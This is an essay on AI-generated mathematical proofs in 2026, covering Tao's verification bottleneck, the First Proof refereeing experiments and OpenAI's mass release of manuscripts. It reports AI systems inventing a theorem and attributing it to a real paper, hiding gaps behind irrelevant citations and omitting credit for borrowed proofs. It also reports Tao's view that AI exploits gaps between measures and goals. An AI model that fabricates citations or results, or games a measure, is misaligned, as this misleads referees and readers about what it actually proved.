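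Tao is willing to let journals use AI tools to sort submissions, as they already use software to detect plagiarism. The tools could flag papers that have too little verification, fail to credit earlier work or are presented incoherently. He expects such filters to be controversial but thinks they would save experts' attention. Passing a filter would not mean a paper is accepted, and he does not believe journals can do without human referees.

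Some checks of this kind don't require the software to follow the mathematics. The newsletter *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes an automated audit that checked half a million papers, more than any editor has time to check by hand, and found more than 10,000 violations of conflict-of-interest rules in peer review.

Tao's argument is more convincing about the community than about referees. A mathematics paper usually gets only one approving report, which adds very little to its acceptance. Most acceptance comes over the following years, as other people use the theorem. A journal that replaced its referees with AI would therefore lose less acceptance than Tao implies, at least at first. But it would no longer require anyone besides the author to read the paper, and for an obscure result, the referee may be the only other reader for years.

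### A talk the author can give

Tao also wants to ask more of authors. His rule of thumb is that a result should be published only if its authors can show they are able to give "a clear, expert-level talk" on it that is correct and properly credits earlier work. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a proof assistant has verified it.

The rule would partly restore the old link between the number of papers and the number of people who understand them. If an author needs two weeks to learn an AI-written proof well enough to give the talk, they can publish at most 26 such papers a year, however many proofs the AI system writes. That is still far more than most mathematicians publish, and refereeing them would take more than 200 hours. The rule would only slow the flood of papers, but it would keep out people who submit proofs by the hundred and those on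 the Erdős website who say they can't judge what they have posted.

Enforcing it would be harder. If authors only have to state that they could give the talk, the rule will stop only the honest ones. If an editor asks for the talk itself, someone has to listen and ask questions, but an hour of this would be less work than a full report and would be hard to bluff through. Tao's essay lists *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, as an existing model.

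A talk would test whether the author understands the argument, but even after a good one, a referee or a proof assistant would still have to check the proof. Katz missed the flaw in Wiles's proof when he heard Wiles lecture on it.

Holding back proofs that nobody can explain also has a drawback. A verified proof tells mathematicians that a statement is true, which can save them years of trying to disprove it. Tao calls such a proof incomplete rather than worthless, and it could still appear somewhere other than a journal. His essay lists Palomar, a registry for formalized proofs, among the new kinds of infrastructure that mathematics needs.

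### Weinreich's objections

Tao has proposed on social media that some of the prestige for being first to prove a theorem should go to the people who verify and digest such proofs. Weinreich doesn't believe this will happen. Checking a flood of AI-generated papers, he writes, "doesn't sound prestigious. It sounds boring." He asks his readers how many of the thousands of papers to come they would agree to referee.

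He expects AI companies to respond as they did with proofs, by offering to let machines do the work. Mathematicians increasingly use AI to scan manuscripts for mistakes, and he thinks automated refereeing is only a small step further. Journals may also have less to referee than they expect, because people at AI companies can get credit by publishing their results themselves and have no reason to wait for a journal. Within a week of the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, tens of follow-up papers had appeared, many written with a lot of help from AI.

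Weinreich also doubts that people who use AI to understand a proof contribute much themselves. His example is Tao's blog post explaining the Jacobian counterexample, which Tao says reports AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to a trick in which a chess novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to get a win and a loss, or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

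The comparison is unfair to anyone who comes to understand the explanation. The novice could not explain any of the moves after the game, but an author who can answer an expert's questions has learned something, wherever the explanation came from. Tao's talk rule would stop an author who only relays an explanation, but not one who understands it.

Weinreich's point about prestige is harder to answer. Tao concedes that mathematicians value refereeing less than proving theorems, and he wants them to put less emphasis on being first and more on refereeing and explaining. But refereeing has long been essential without becoming prestigious, and more and duller papers are unlikely to change that. Mathematicians do volunteer when the results are famous. According to Torres, Tao announced a public repository in October where specialists could correct and improve OpenAI's write-ups of its new proofs.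 But mathematicians may not do the same for an unknown author's lemma.

Referees could be rewarded with money instead of prestige. The First Proof project gave its referees research grants funded by donations from AI companies. Weinreich objects that those referees were judging the same companies' products. A fund with no ties to the companies could avoid this conflict of interest, but more money would not quickly produce more specialists in a narrow field.

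Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, accepts part of Weinreich's prediction but draws a different conclusion. He calls responsibility for correctness "the cheap half" and says that machines can now take it over. The other half, which is reading a proof, relating it to other work, repairing it and teaching it, takes researchers years. AI companies benefit from this work without paying for it, much as a factory may leave others to pay for cleaning up a river it pollutes. In his view, automating the search for errors is no disaster as long as somebody funds the rest.

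András Juhász of Oxford rejects the wider call to oppose AI. He admits he too fears for his job, but in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) he argues that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. He answers Weinreich's opposition in general but leaves open who will do the refereeing.

Weinreich's proposal for journals resembles Tao's rule. Anyone who showed an authoritative understanding of a work could claim co-ownership of it, even after publication, and journals would decide what counts as understanding. He admits this would take immense amounts of time, since explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course, but he expects mathematicians to have that time if they no longer write papers. However, the scheme would require far more human attention per paper than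 refereeing does now, so it could cover only a small part of what AI produces.

### AI as a referee

The Leiden Declaration lets publishers decide whether referees may use AI. Where publishers allow it, the declaration asks referees to say how they used AI and to take responsibility for any significant recommendation. One person De Bie wrote to was more enthusiastic and hoped that an AI editor would reject papers more kindly than human editors do.

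The best evidence on how well AI finds errors in mathematics is mixed. Most of the answers that Aletheia's checker passed were wrong, but a specialized system found an error that leading models had missed twelve times. This evidence comes from research problems and AI-written drafts, and ordinary journal submissions may be easier or harder to check.

A filter that is too weak to pick out rare correct proofs could still be useful to a journal, because a much larger share of a journal's papers are sound. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues on First Proof problems, the best filter rejected 62 percent of wrong solutions while losing at most 5 percent of correct ones. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, half of them with a fatal error. If the filter did equally well there, it would remove 31 of the 50 bad papers and two or three of the 50 good ones, leaving about 67 for the referees and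 cutting their work by a third. If submissions then grew by a third, referees would still have about 11 percent fewer papers than at the start.

The journal would also have rejected two or three sound papers based only on the AI system's output, and their authors would have good reason to complain. It could avoid this by using the system to flag suspected errors and having a person decide whether they are real. If the system flags a particular line, a referee can often check it in minutes. A report that finds no errors is much less useful, because the system may have missed one.

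## What happened when AI proofs arrived by the hundred?

Two events in 2026 came close to testing Tao's claim directly. In June, thirty mathematicians graded the proofs, including the bad ones, that four AI systems had written for the same ten problems. In October, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts in one day, and more than half had no formal proof of the main result.

### Why First Proof brought in referees

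Tao's remark about "a definite verification bottleneck" referred to First Proof's February experiment. AI systems together solved at least six of its ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but some of their solutions were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much the AI had done alone. The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves and recruited experts to grade every solution.

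*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Candidate problems were first tried on several leading models, under terms that stopped the providers from keeping the questions. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper that nearly contained the answer. None of the models solved any of the final ten. Each competing system then had 24 hours to attempt all ten without human help, with up to 12 pages per solution.

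One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check each other's work. A team based mainly at ETH Zürich built ProofCouncil, a Princeton team built Momus, and a UCLA group co-led by Tao built the Moonshot Harness. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

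The referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. Two or three of them graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution with a mathematical gap needed only minor revisions if the referee was sure a specialist could fix it and nobody would have to check the fix. A solution passed if it was graded essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

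| System | Solutions | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness | 10 | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, five of them as essentially flawless. Referees rejected 19 and asked for major revisions to three. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but no single system solved all seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants.

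How hard a problem was for people did not always predict how hard it was for AI. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the work behind Problem 6, but ChatGPT wrote an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth estimated that Problem 4 had taken him about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

### What it cost to read them

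If each referee worked eight hours on both days, the 39 solutions took 480 hours of expert time, or about 12 hours per solution and 28 hours for each one that passed. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost $117 to generate. If expert time is worth $100 an hour, reading those ten cost about $12,000, roughly a hundred times as much.

Part of this difference comes from having two or three referees per solution, where a journal would usually have one. The 480 hours covered 78 to 117 reports, or four to six hours each. With one referee per solution, reading ChatGPT's work would still have cost 35 to 50 times as much as producing it. This strongly supports Tao's claim, at least when people do all the checking.

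The ratio was much lower for the Moonshot Harness because its computing cost far more. Reading its solutions cost about two and a half times as much as generating them. Despite the extra computing, its solutions passed on the same five problems as ChatGPT's. ProofCouncil did better than ChatGPT and cost less than the Moonshot Harness, so spending more on generation can help, but not reliably.

These referees also had unusually good conditions. Each problem's author had suggested people who knew the subject, and a human solution already existed for comparison. A mathematician who receives an AI-written proof of an open problem has no human solution to compare it with, and may not know who else could judge it.

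The 44 percent pass rate is much higher than the 1 or 2 percent Tao mentioned in March. But each First Proof problem already had a proof of eight pages or fewer, and nobody knows whether an open Erdős problem has a short proof. The same system could do well on First Proof problems and almost always fail on open Erdős problems.

### Wrong proofs that read well

Referees kept noticing that the AI systems wrote out the routine parts of an argument in great detail but rushed the hardest step. There, a solution might refer to "standard arguments" or cite a paper that did not contain the needed result.

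ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 is the crudest example. It invented a theorem, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the required result from it in a few lines. The invented theorem was essentially the problem itself. All three referees caught this, but a reader who trusted the citation would have seen what looked like a short, valid proof.

ChatGPT's mistake on Problem 5 was harder to spot. The problem is whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT cited a result as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. The exceptions have probability zero in the equilibrium ChatGPT had already found, but a second equilibrium could consist entirely of those exceptions, which is what the proof had to rule out. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find the error subtle. ProofCouncil solved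 the same problem correctly, using a different argument from the human proof and proving a slightly stronger result.

A wrong proof can also take up more time than a right one. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil cited two sources for a fact it relied on, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and then debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revisions.

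Several of the worst gaps were hidden behind citations, which journal referees tend to take on trust. Referees of AI-written proofs therefore have to open the cited paper whenever an important step depends on it.

Some correct solutions used other people's work without credit. Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them did not cite his paper. ProofCouncil followed his proof line by line in places and kept his labels for the parts of the diagram. A referee who was evidently Schwartz called another of these omissions "pretty shocking". A human author would probably have been rejected immediately for this.

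All three solutions still passed, because the rules did not allow a correct, comprehensible proof to be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. A pass in First Proof therefore means that the mathematics is right or easily fixed. *From Solvers to Research* points out that a solution can pass without being ready to publish.

Other researchers have since used the referees' reports to test AI graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test built from the 39 solutions, in which a grader has to find the errors that the referees found. The test excludes one system, whose proofs had too many errors each, and any solutions on which the referees disagreed. This gives a clear answer key but removes the borderline cases, where a journal would most need help.

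### Who paid for the refereeing

Weinreich objected that AI companies funded the referees who judged their products. The organisers have rules that answer part of this objection. They accept donations from AI companies only without conditions, and by June had received money from Anthropic and OpenAI. They spend it on creating problems and assessing solutions, including a modest research grant for each referee, but not on paying the editorial board or the directors. They also asked foundations for money to test the academic teams' systems. The people who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026.

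Anonymity probably protects the grading better than the spending rules do, since referees can't favour a donor without knowing which solution is the donor's. Referees might still recognize a model's style, and the editors, who gave the final verdicts, knew which system was which. But the organisers published every solution, report and verdict, so readers can look for bias. The verdicts show little sign of it. OpenAI's system failed on half the problems in June, and Anthropic's entry did worse than OpenAI's in October.

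The project depends partly on donors who could stop giving if they disliked the results. The organisers had reduced this risk by October, when their funders also included DARPA and two other funds with no model in the test.

### The third batch

For the next round, whose results First Proof (2026) announced on October 14, the organisers changed the scoring to run from −1 to 1, so a system could lose points for a wrong answer. If a correct proof earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, answering would raise a system's expected score only if its chance of being right was above 50 percent. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the new scoring makes the burden of reading wrong proofs part of the evaluation.

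ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A harness called MerLean solved four. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Humanize, built on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

Astra's run cost $36, or about $5 per correct solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost $23 per correct solution four months earlier, in June, though the comparison is rough because both the problems and the scoring had changed. The organisers again needed thirty experts for two days to read the proofs.

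A weak system can create work for other people. Humanize spent about $2,000 and produced ten solutions with major errors, all of which experts had to read. Siege declined to answer five problems, which left the referees five fewer solutions to read, but at least one other system solved each of those problems.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil used Astra as one of its models, so more computing could supply some of the missing citations.

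Few teams can assemble thirty experts. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a test of its own system, Ansatz, on the same ten problems, in which a second language model compared the system's results with the published answers. The paper states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. The comparison would not detect a flawed argument that reached the right answer.

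### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, written by a model it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6 percent of the problems the model tried.

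Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each published result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, and each full solution between $1,700 and $17,000. Ideas at that price are far from free, but they would usually cost less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take.

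OpenAI had formal proofs for only 300 of the 719 manuscripts (down from 722), or about 42 percent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. All ten results in an August release had come with a Lean certificate, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company had thirty times as many formal proofs in October as in August, but it also published 419 manuscripts without one. It could have held these back until the model had formalized them. By publishing them first, it left much of the checking to other people.

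Refereeing the papers would take less time than the reaction suggests. At an average of eight to ten hours each, 419 papers would take about 3,400 to 4,200 hours, or two people's work for a year. That is about 1 percent of the time needed to referee a year's mathematics papers on arXiv at the same rate.

These averages don't fit the October papers well, though. One is 199 pages long, and many concern questions that only a few specialists can judge. The papers all arrived on the same day, when those specialists had other work to do. The specialists also could not question the author as Katz questioned Wiles. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model was not public and that OpenAI supplied prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

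More than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge about the release, using words like "overwhelming" and "surreal". According to Constantin, the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called it "the beginning, not the completion".

### One wrong sign

On October 7, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

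Suppose, for example, that an author wants to build an object for which a certain quantity is zero, and calculates the quantity as a − a. If a sign is wrong and the quantity is really a + a, it equals 2a, and the object lacks the intended property. Two later papers assume the object has this property and work out the consequences. Every step in them may be valid, but they prove nothing about the original question, because no object with the property has been found.

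A referee who saw only one of the later papers would probably have missed the problem. Lean would have caught it if the formal proof had included the construction instead of assuming it.

When people write papers, others usually have months or years to find such a mistake before anyone builds on it. OpenAI's model produced the dependent papers before anyone outside the company had read the first one.

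A more prominent result in the release depends on other papers in the same way. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The model's 62-page paper would extend this to solutions in fractions, a famous open problem. Its proof uses two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10. An expert could therefore find every step in the paper correct and still not know whether the theorem is true.

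Formal proof removes most of this difficulty. The release also includes a theorem about the zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line at ½. Earlier results had ruled out zeros only in a thin region at each edge of the strip. The new theorem rules out zeros to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8.

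The theorem's paper is 199 pages long, and four others in the release cite it. But the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mistake in the statement. Someone outside OpenAI also repeated the check. A mathematician can therefore rely on the theorem without reading the paper.

### Who checked the rest

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts and repaired 14 others by October 10. Together these make up 2.4 percent of the total. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level, which is fair, since referees often ask for corrections before a paper appears.

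The percentage is a poor estimate of how many of the papers are wrong, because it reflects only the errors that people had found in four days, when they had read only a fraction of the work. A manuscript with no recorded correction may be sound, or nobody may have read it carefully. The number of papers that an expert has read and vouched for would be much more informative, but a list of withdrawals and repairs doesn't include it.

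The formalized results also needed human attention. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The 300 statements come from many fields, so checking them requires many different experts.

Some specialists recognized the methods quickly. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), posted two days after the release, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from the study of dynamical systems. He found it in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Someone who knows a method this well can go straight to the places where it might fail. But Sauer's comment is only a first reaction, and most of the manuscripts received less attention than the ones that impressed experts.

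### Four results and how long they waited

The best-known AI results of 2026 fared very differently from the typical October manuscript. The Jacobian counterexample was the easiest to settle. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus over time. A proof has to cover every case. OpenAI's models found one on October 18 and translated it into Lean the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. By comparison, volunteers had needed three weeks to formalize the proof of Marton's conjecture. OpenAI published both versions of its proof on October 26.

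The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving three of n true-or-false variables, the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis was that no method could reduce it below some fixed fraction of n. On October 26, OpenAI released an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, along with a Lean proof.

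Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on October 16. A second proof gives mathematicians more confidence in a theorem and often takes years to appear, but here it took about a week.

On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof came with a Lean version, but a committee of five outside experts still examined it and accepted it in November. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

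| Result | Made public | Formal check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | July | Isabelle, same day | Readers could test the formula by hand |
| Local smoothing | October 26 | Lean, one day after the proof was found | OpenAI published both versions together |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 26 | Lean proof with the release | Simpler proofs within days |
| Quantum Yang–Mills | October 26 | Lean proof with the release | Five experts accepted it in November and criticized the credit |

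A computer had checked the proofs of all four results by the day of the announcement. If verification means establishing that a formal statement follows from the axioms, it was no longer the bottleneck for these results.

The Yang–Mills proof took longest to win acceptance because people had to check things that Lean can't. The definition of a quantum field theory is complicated, and only people who know both the physics and the mathematics can say whether a formal version captures what they mean by one. They also have to know the earlier literature to judge whether it gets enough credit. People must check these same things in the 419 unformalized manuscripts, along with the proofs themselves.

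These four cases are also a very favourable sample. They were important enough for companies to spend computing time on formal proofs and for experts to look at them immediately. A correct solution to an obscure problem might wait years for someone to check it.

OpenAI also chose which results to publish. About 3,600 of the 4,000 problems it gave the model do not appear in the October release. The model may have produced no answer to many of them, or thousands of wrong answers that the company checked and rejected. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how much checking each published result took. First Proof's organisers chose the problems before the test and published all the failures, so its 39 solutions from June are better evidence of how much checking a result takes than OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

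## Once a proof is known to be correct, what is still scarce?

By the autumn of 2026, an AI company could often formalize an important proof within days, so checking its correctness was no longer the slowest step. Tao had already begun to describe the bottleneck differently in his August essay, where he asked what mathematicians want from a solved problem.

### Five stages

Tao starts with the simplest goal, which is to solve as many open problems as possible. People who aim only at this produce many wrong proofs. Long before AI, every mathematician with a public email address received a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao adds a requirement to rule out wrong proofs, finds that something else can still go wrong, and repeats this until he has five stages, beginning with proof generation.

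| Goal so far | What can still go wrong | Stage he adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generate proofs | Many of them are wrong | Verification |
| Generate and verify them | Nobody understands a proof well enough to explain it | Exposition |
| Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians don't take up the result | Publication |
| Also win acceptance for them | The result stays outside the standard theory of its field | Canonicalization |

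Tao calls the work of absorbing a result into textbooks "canonicalization". Mathematicians state the result at its natural level of generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and connect it to neighbouring results. Ruzsa did part of this work for Freiman's theorem about sets with few sums when he found a cleaner argument for it. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. AI models depend on it too, because they learned mathematics from theories that people had already tidied up.

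Tao expects a backlog before each stage after the first, and calls the result "proof indigestion". As an invented example, suppose that each month AI generates 1,000 proofs, and that mathematicians and their tools can verify 500, write up 100, publish 50 and work 5 into the standard theory. All four queues would grow. Doubling the number of verified proofs would lengthen the queue for exposition, and still only 5 results a month would enter the standard theory. Tao gives no figures, so his essay is more useful for showing where backlogs might form than for predicting their size.

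### When a measure becomes a target

Mathematicians used to get most of these things together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a new technique, other people learned it, students wrote dissertations about it, and eventually somebody put it in a textbook. Counting solved problems was therefore a fair way to measure overall progress.

Tao thinks AI will break this connection because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He gives two reasons why AI is likely to have this effect in mathematics. First, generative AI is built to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what people wanted to measure. Second, AI companies gain financially from achievements they can quote, such as the number of famous problems their models have solved.

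In the essay, Tao compares the present to the crisis that followed Russell's paradox of 1901, when mathematicians found that their informal ideas about sets contradicted each other. They spent about thirty years writing down explicit rules, which later made proof assistants possible. Tao wants mathematicians today to be as explicit about what they value. The comparison is encouraging, but the outcome will probably be less tidy this time, because no program can check a result's value the way Lean checks its proof.

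On September 11, twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, made a similar argument in a declaration that he posted on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao, 2026). They argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified over many years. They see solving problems as only a proxy for understanding, and fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". By late September, about 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration, according to Weinreich.

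The argument is a good reason to stop counting solutions, but it doesn't show that AI's solutions lack insight. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, finds the papers in OpenAI's October release "atrociously written" but still sees tremendous ideas in them (*Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari, 2026). If he is right, the papers contain insight that someone still has to extract.

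### Writing that is too smooth

AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly, as First Proof's referees noticed in June. Tao expects models to improve considerably at this. He also worries that a proof can be too polished, a fault that such improvement could make worse.

When people write up a proof, the parts they found difficult tend to show. The author apologizes for a clumsy step, changes notation, or states one lemma with unusual care. Tao calls this natural friction and says it shows readers where to slow down. An AI system that smooths out every sentence removes these signals along with the typos, and the hard steps then look as easy as the routine ones.

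Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he struggled through as a young and very frustrated reader. He came to understand how Bourgain thought and later sought out his papers. But Tao is an unusual reader, and others presumably gave up. The example is better support for marking the difficult places in a paper than for leaving the paper hard to read.

### One counterexample, explained

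Levent Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows what digestion involves. The counterexample is a polynomial map that can be undone near every point but not as a whole. Tao posted an explanation of it the day after the announcement (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao, 2026).

The formula looks like a remarkable coincidence. It consists of three polynomials of degree at most seven, and three general polynomials of that degree would have 360 coefficients in total. For the determinant to be constant, all its coefficients other than the constant term, as many as 1,329, must be zero. A reader can confirm that they are zero without learning why.

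Tao's explanation, which adapts a geometric one that had already appeared online, starts by multiplying a linear polynomial, ax + by, by a quadratic one, cx² + dxy + ey², to get a cubic. Undoing this means recovering the two factors from the cubic. But a cubic with three different linear factors can be split in three ways, since any of the three can be the linear polynomial and the other two make up the quadratic. Several inputs therefore give the same output, so the multiplication has no inverse that works everywhere.

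Near any one input, the multiplication can be undone. If the linear factor and the quadratic have no root in common, a small change to the cubic moves the roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to which factor. The factors are still ambiguous in scale, because doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic gives the same product. Tao removes this ambiguity by requiring that a²e − abd + cb² = 1. The left side is zero exactly when the factors share a root, so the condition also ensures that they don't.

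The map now behaves as the conjecture forbids, but its inputs don't yet form ordinary three-dimensional space. They have four dimensions, because they consist of five coefficients with one condition. Tao therefore keeps only the cubics in which the coefficient of x²y is 1, so ad + bc = 1. When a is not zero, the two conditions determine d and e from the other three numbers. When a is zero, the conditions become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, and the only solution is b = c = 1, although equations of these degrees can have six solutions. The two cases fit together in a way that lets a polynomial change of variables turn the whole set into ordinary three-dimensional space. In the new variables, multiplication becomes Alpöge's formula, apart from trivial changes.

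A reader can now also see where the colliding points come from. The formula sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place. In Tao's variables, these are the three ways to choose a linear factor of

x²y − y³/4 = y(x − y/2)(x + y/2).

Tao could have placed three types of restriction on the cubics, and only one of them produces ordinary space. In the full post on his blog, What's new, he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

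Weinreich objects that AI supplied much of this explanation, but Tao disclosed only that he used a chatbot to discuss various aspects of the problem and to confirm several calculations, which could be a large contribution or a small one. Weinreich also argues that writing is an irreplaceable part of understanding, because people understand best what they have written up themselves. By that standard Tao did the important part, since he set out to write the explanation himself and replaced much of the algebraic geometry with methods from analysis, his own field.

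The speed is harder to reconcile with Tao's view that digestion is slow. He needed about a day for this result, but it was famous and had a short formula. On August 6 he posted another explanation, of a counterexample about shifting functions in time and frequency, and called it only partial (*A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao, 2026). The two posts were 16 days apart. At that pace, one person would need about 16 years to cover the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. Someone also has to work out which of those results deserve such a post, and many may not.

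### Who does the tidying up?

Programmers call the extra work that a shortcut leaves for later "technical debt". The mathematician Henry Cohn applies the term to AI-generated proofs (*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn, 2026). He writes that a messy proof may be correct and contain important ideas, but working through it can be exceptionally unpleasant and slow. Human proofs often start out just as messy, but their authors then try hard to improve them.

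Cohn sees an open problem as part of an exchange. Mathematicians who publish one give others a promising line of work. In return, whoever solves it helps everyone else understand the solution and, where possible, poses new problems. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for many years, and he thinks he gained too, because her solution opened up work he could contribute to. A company that takes hundreds of problems from the literature and publishes solutions that are hard to read doesn't give most of what is expected in return.

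Other people can tidy up a proof, but they get less credit for it than the person who came first. David Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, learned this from his best theorem (*The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, 2026). He announced it as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk and hoped that a younger mathematician would write it up. But by claiming the result, he had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. This is only one case, and it did not involve AI, but an AI company that announces a theorem with a poor write-up removes the same incentive.

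Calegari cites a larger precedent, the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify them in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, though one case took another two decades. The classification was a huge success, but it also cooled interest in the subject, even though rich questions remained. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon then took on a revised version of the proof. Calegari thinks the October results need similar work, and suggests that in the hardest-hit fields the release may feel like the whole classification printed on a smudgy old duplicator and scattered over the floor.

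He admits that tidying up would be thankless by itself. He wants mathematicians to look for new questions in the same areas, and departments to reward this when they hire. To recognize such people, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT suggest that departments give more weight to talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and stop treating papers alone as decisive (*Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026). This would make it harder for candidates to get a job with proofs they don't understand, but it would also favour confident speakers, and hiring committees would need much more time per candidate.

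Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, would give academic credit for what he calls a motivated explanation, which aims to answer the question "how would you think of that?" (*If math is more than proof*, Sanderson, 2026). A proof can open with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, but a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may start with a wrong idea, then repair it. It should also explain why the theorem is the right one to ask about.

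Sanderson concedes that there will never be a version of Lean for such explanations, but he thinks a reader can fairly easily check whether it is clear where each new idea came from. Tao's Jacobian post makes this clear in most places, but not at the start, where he doesn't explain why anyone would think of multiplying polynomials.

Credit matters because good explanations take a long time to produce. Timothy Gowers spent roughly half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject. He said that having a Fields Medal, which most mathematicians don't have, made him feel freer to take on such work. Sanderson acknowledges that his proposal would raise the status of work like his own, although he works outside universities and would gain little from academic credit.

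Tao published the essays by Cohn, Calegari and Sanderson as guest posts on his blog, so their broad agreement with him is weaker evidence than if the essays had appeared in unconnected places.

### A shortage of good problems

On September 8 Tao wrote that identifying a promising problem was now the scarce and precious resource. That step comes before any of his five stages.

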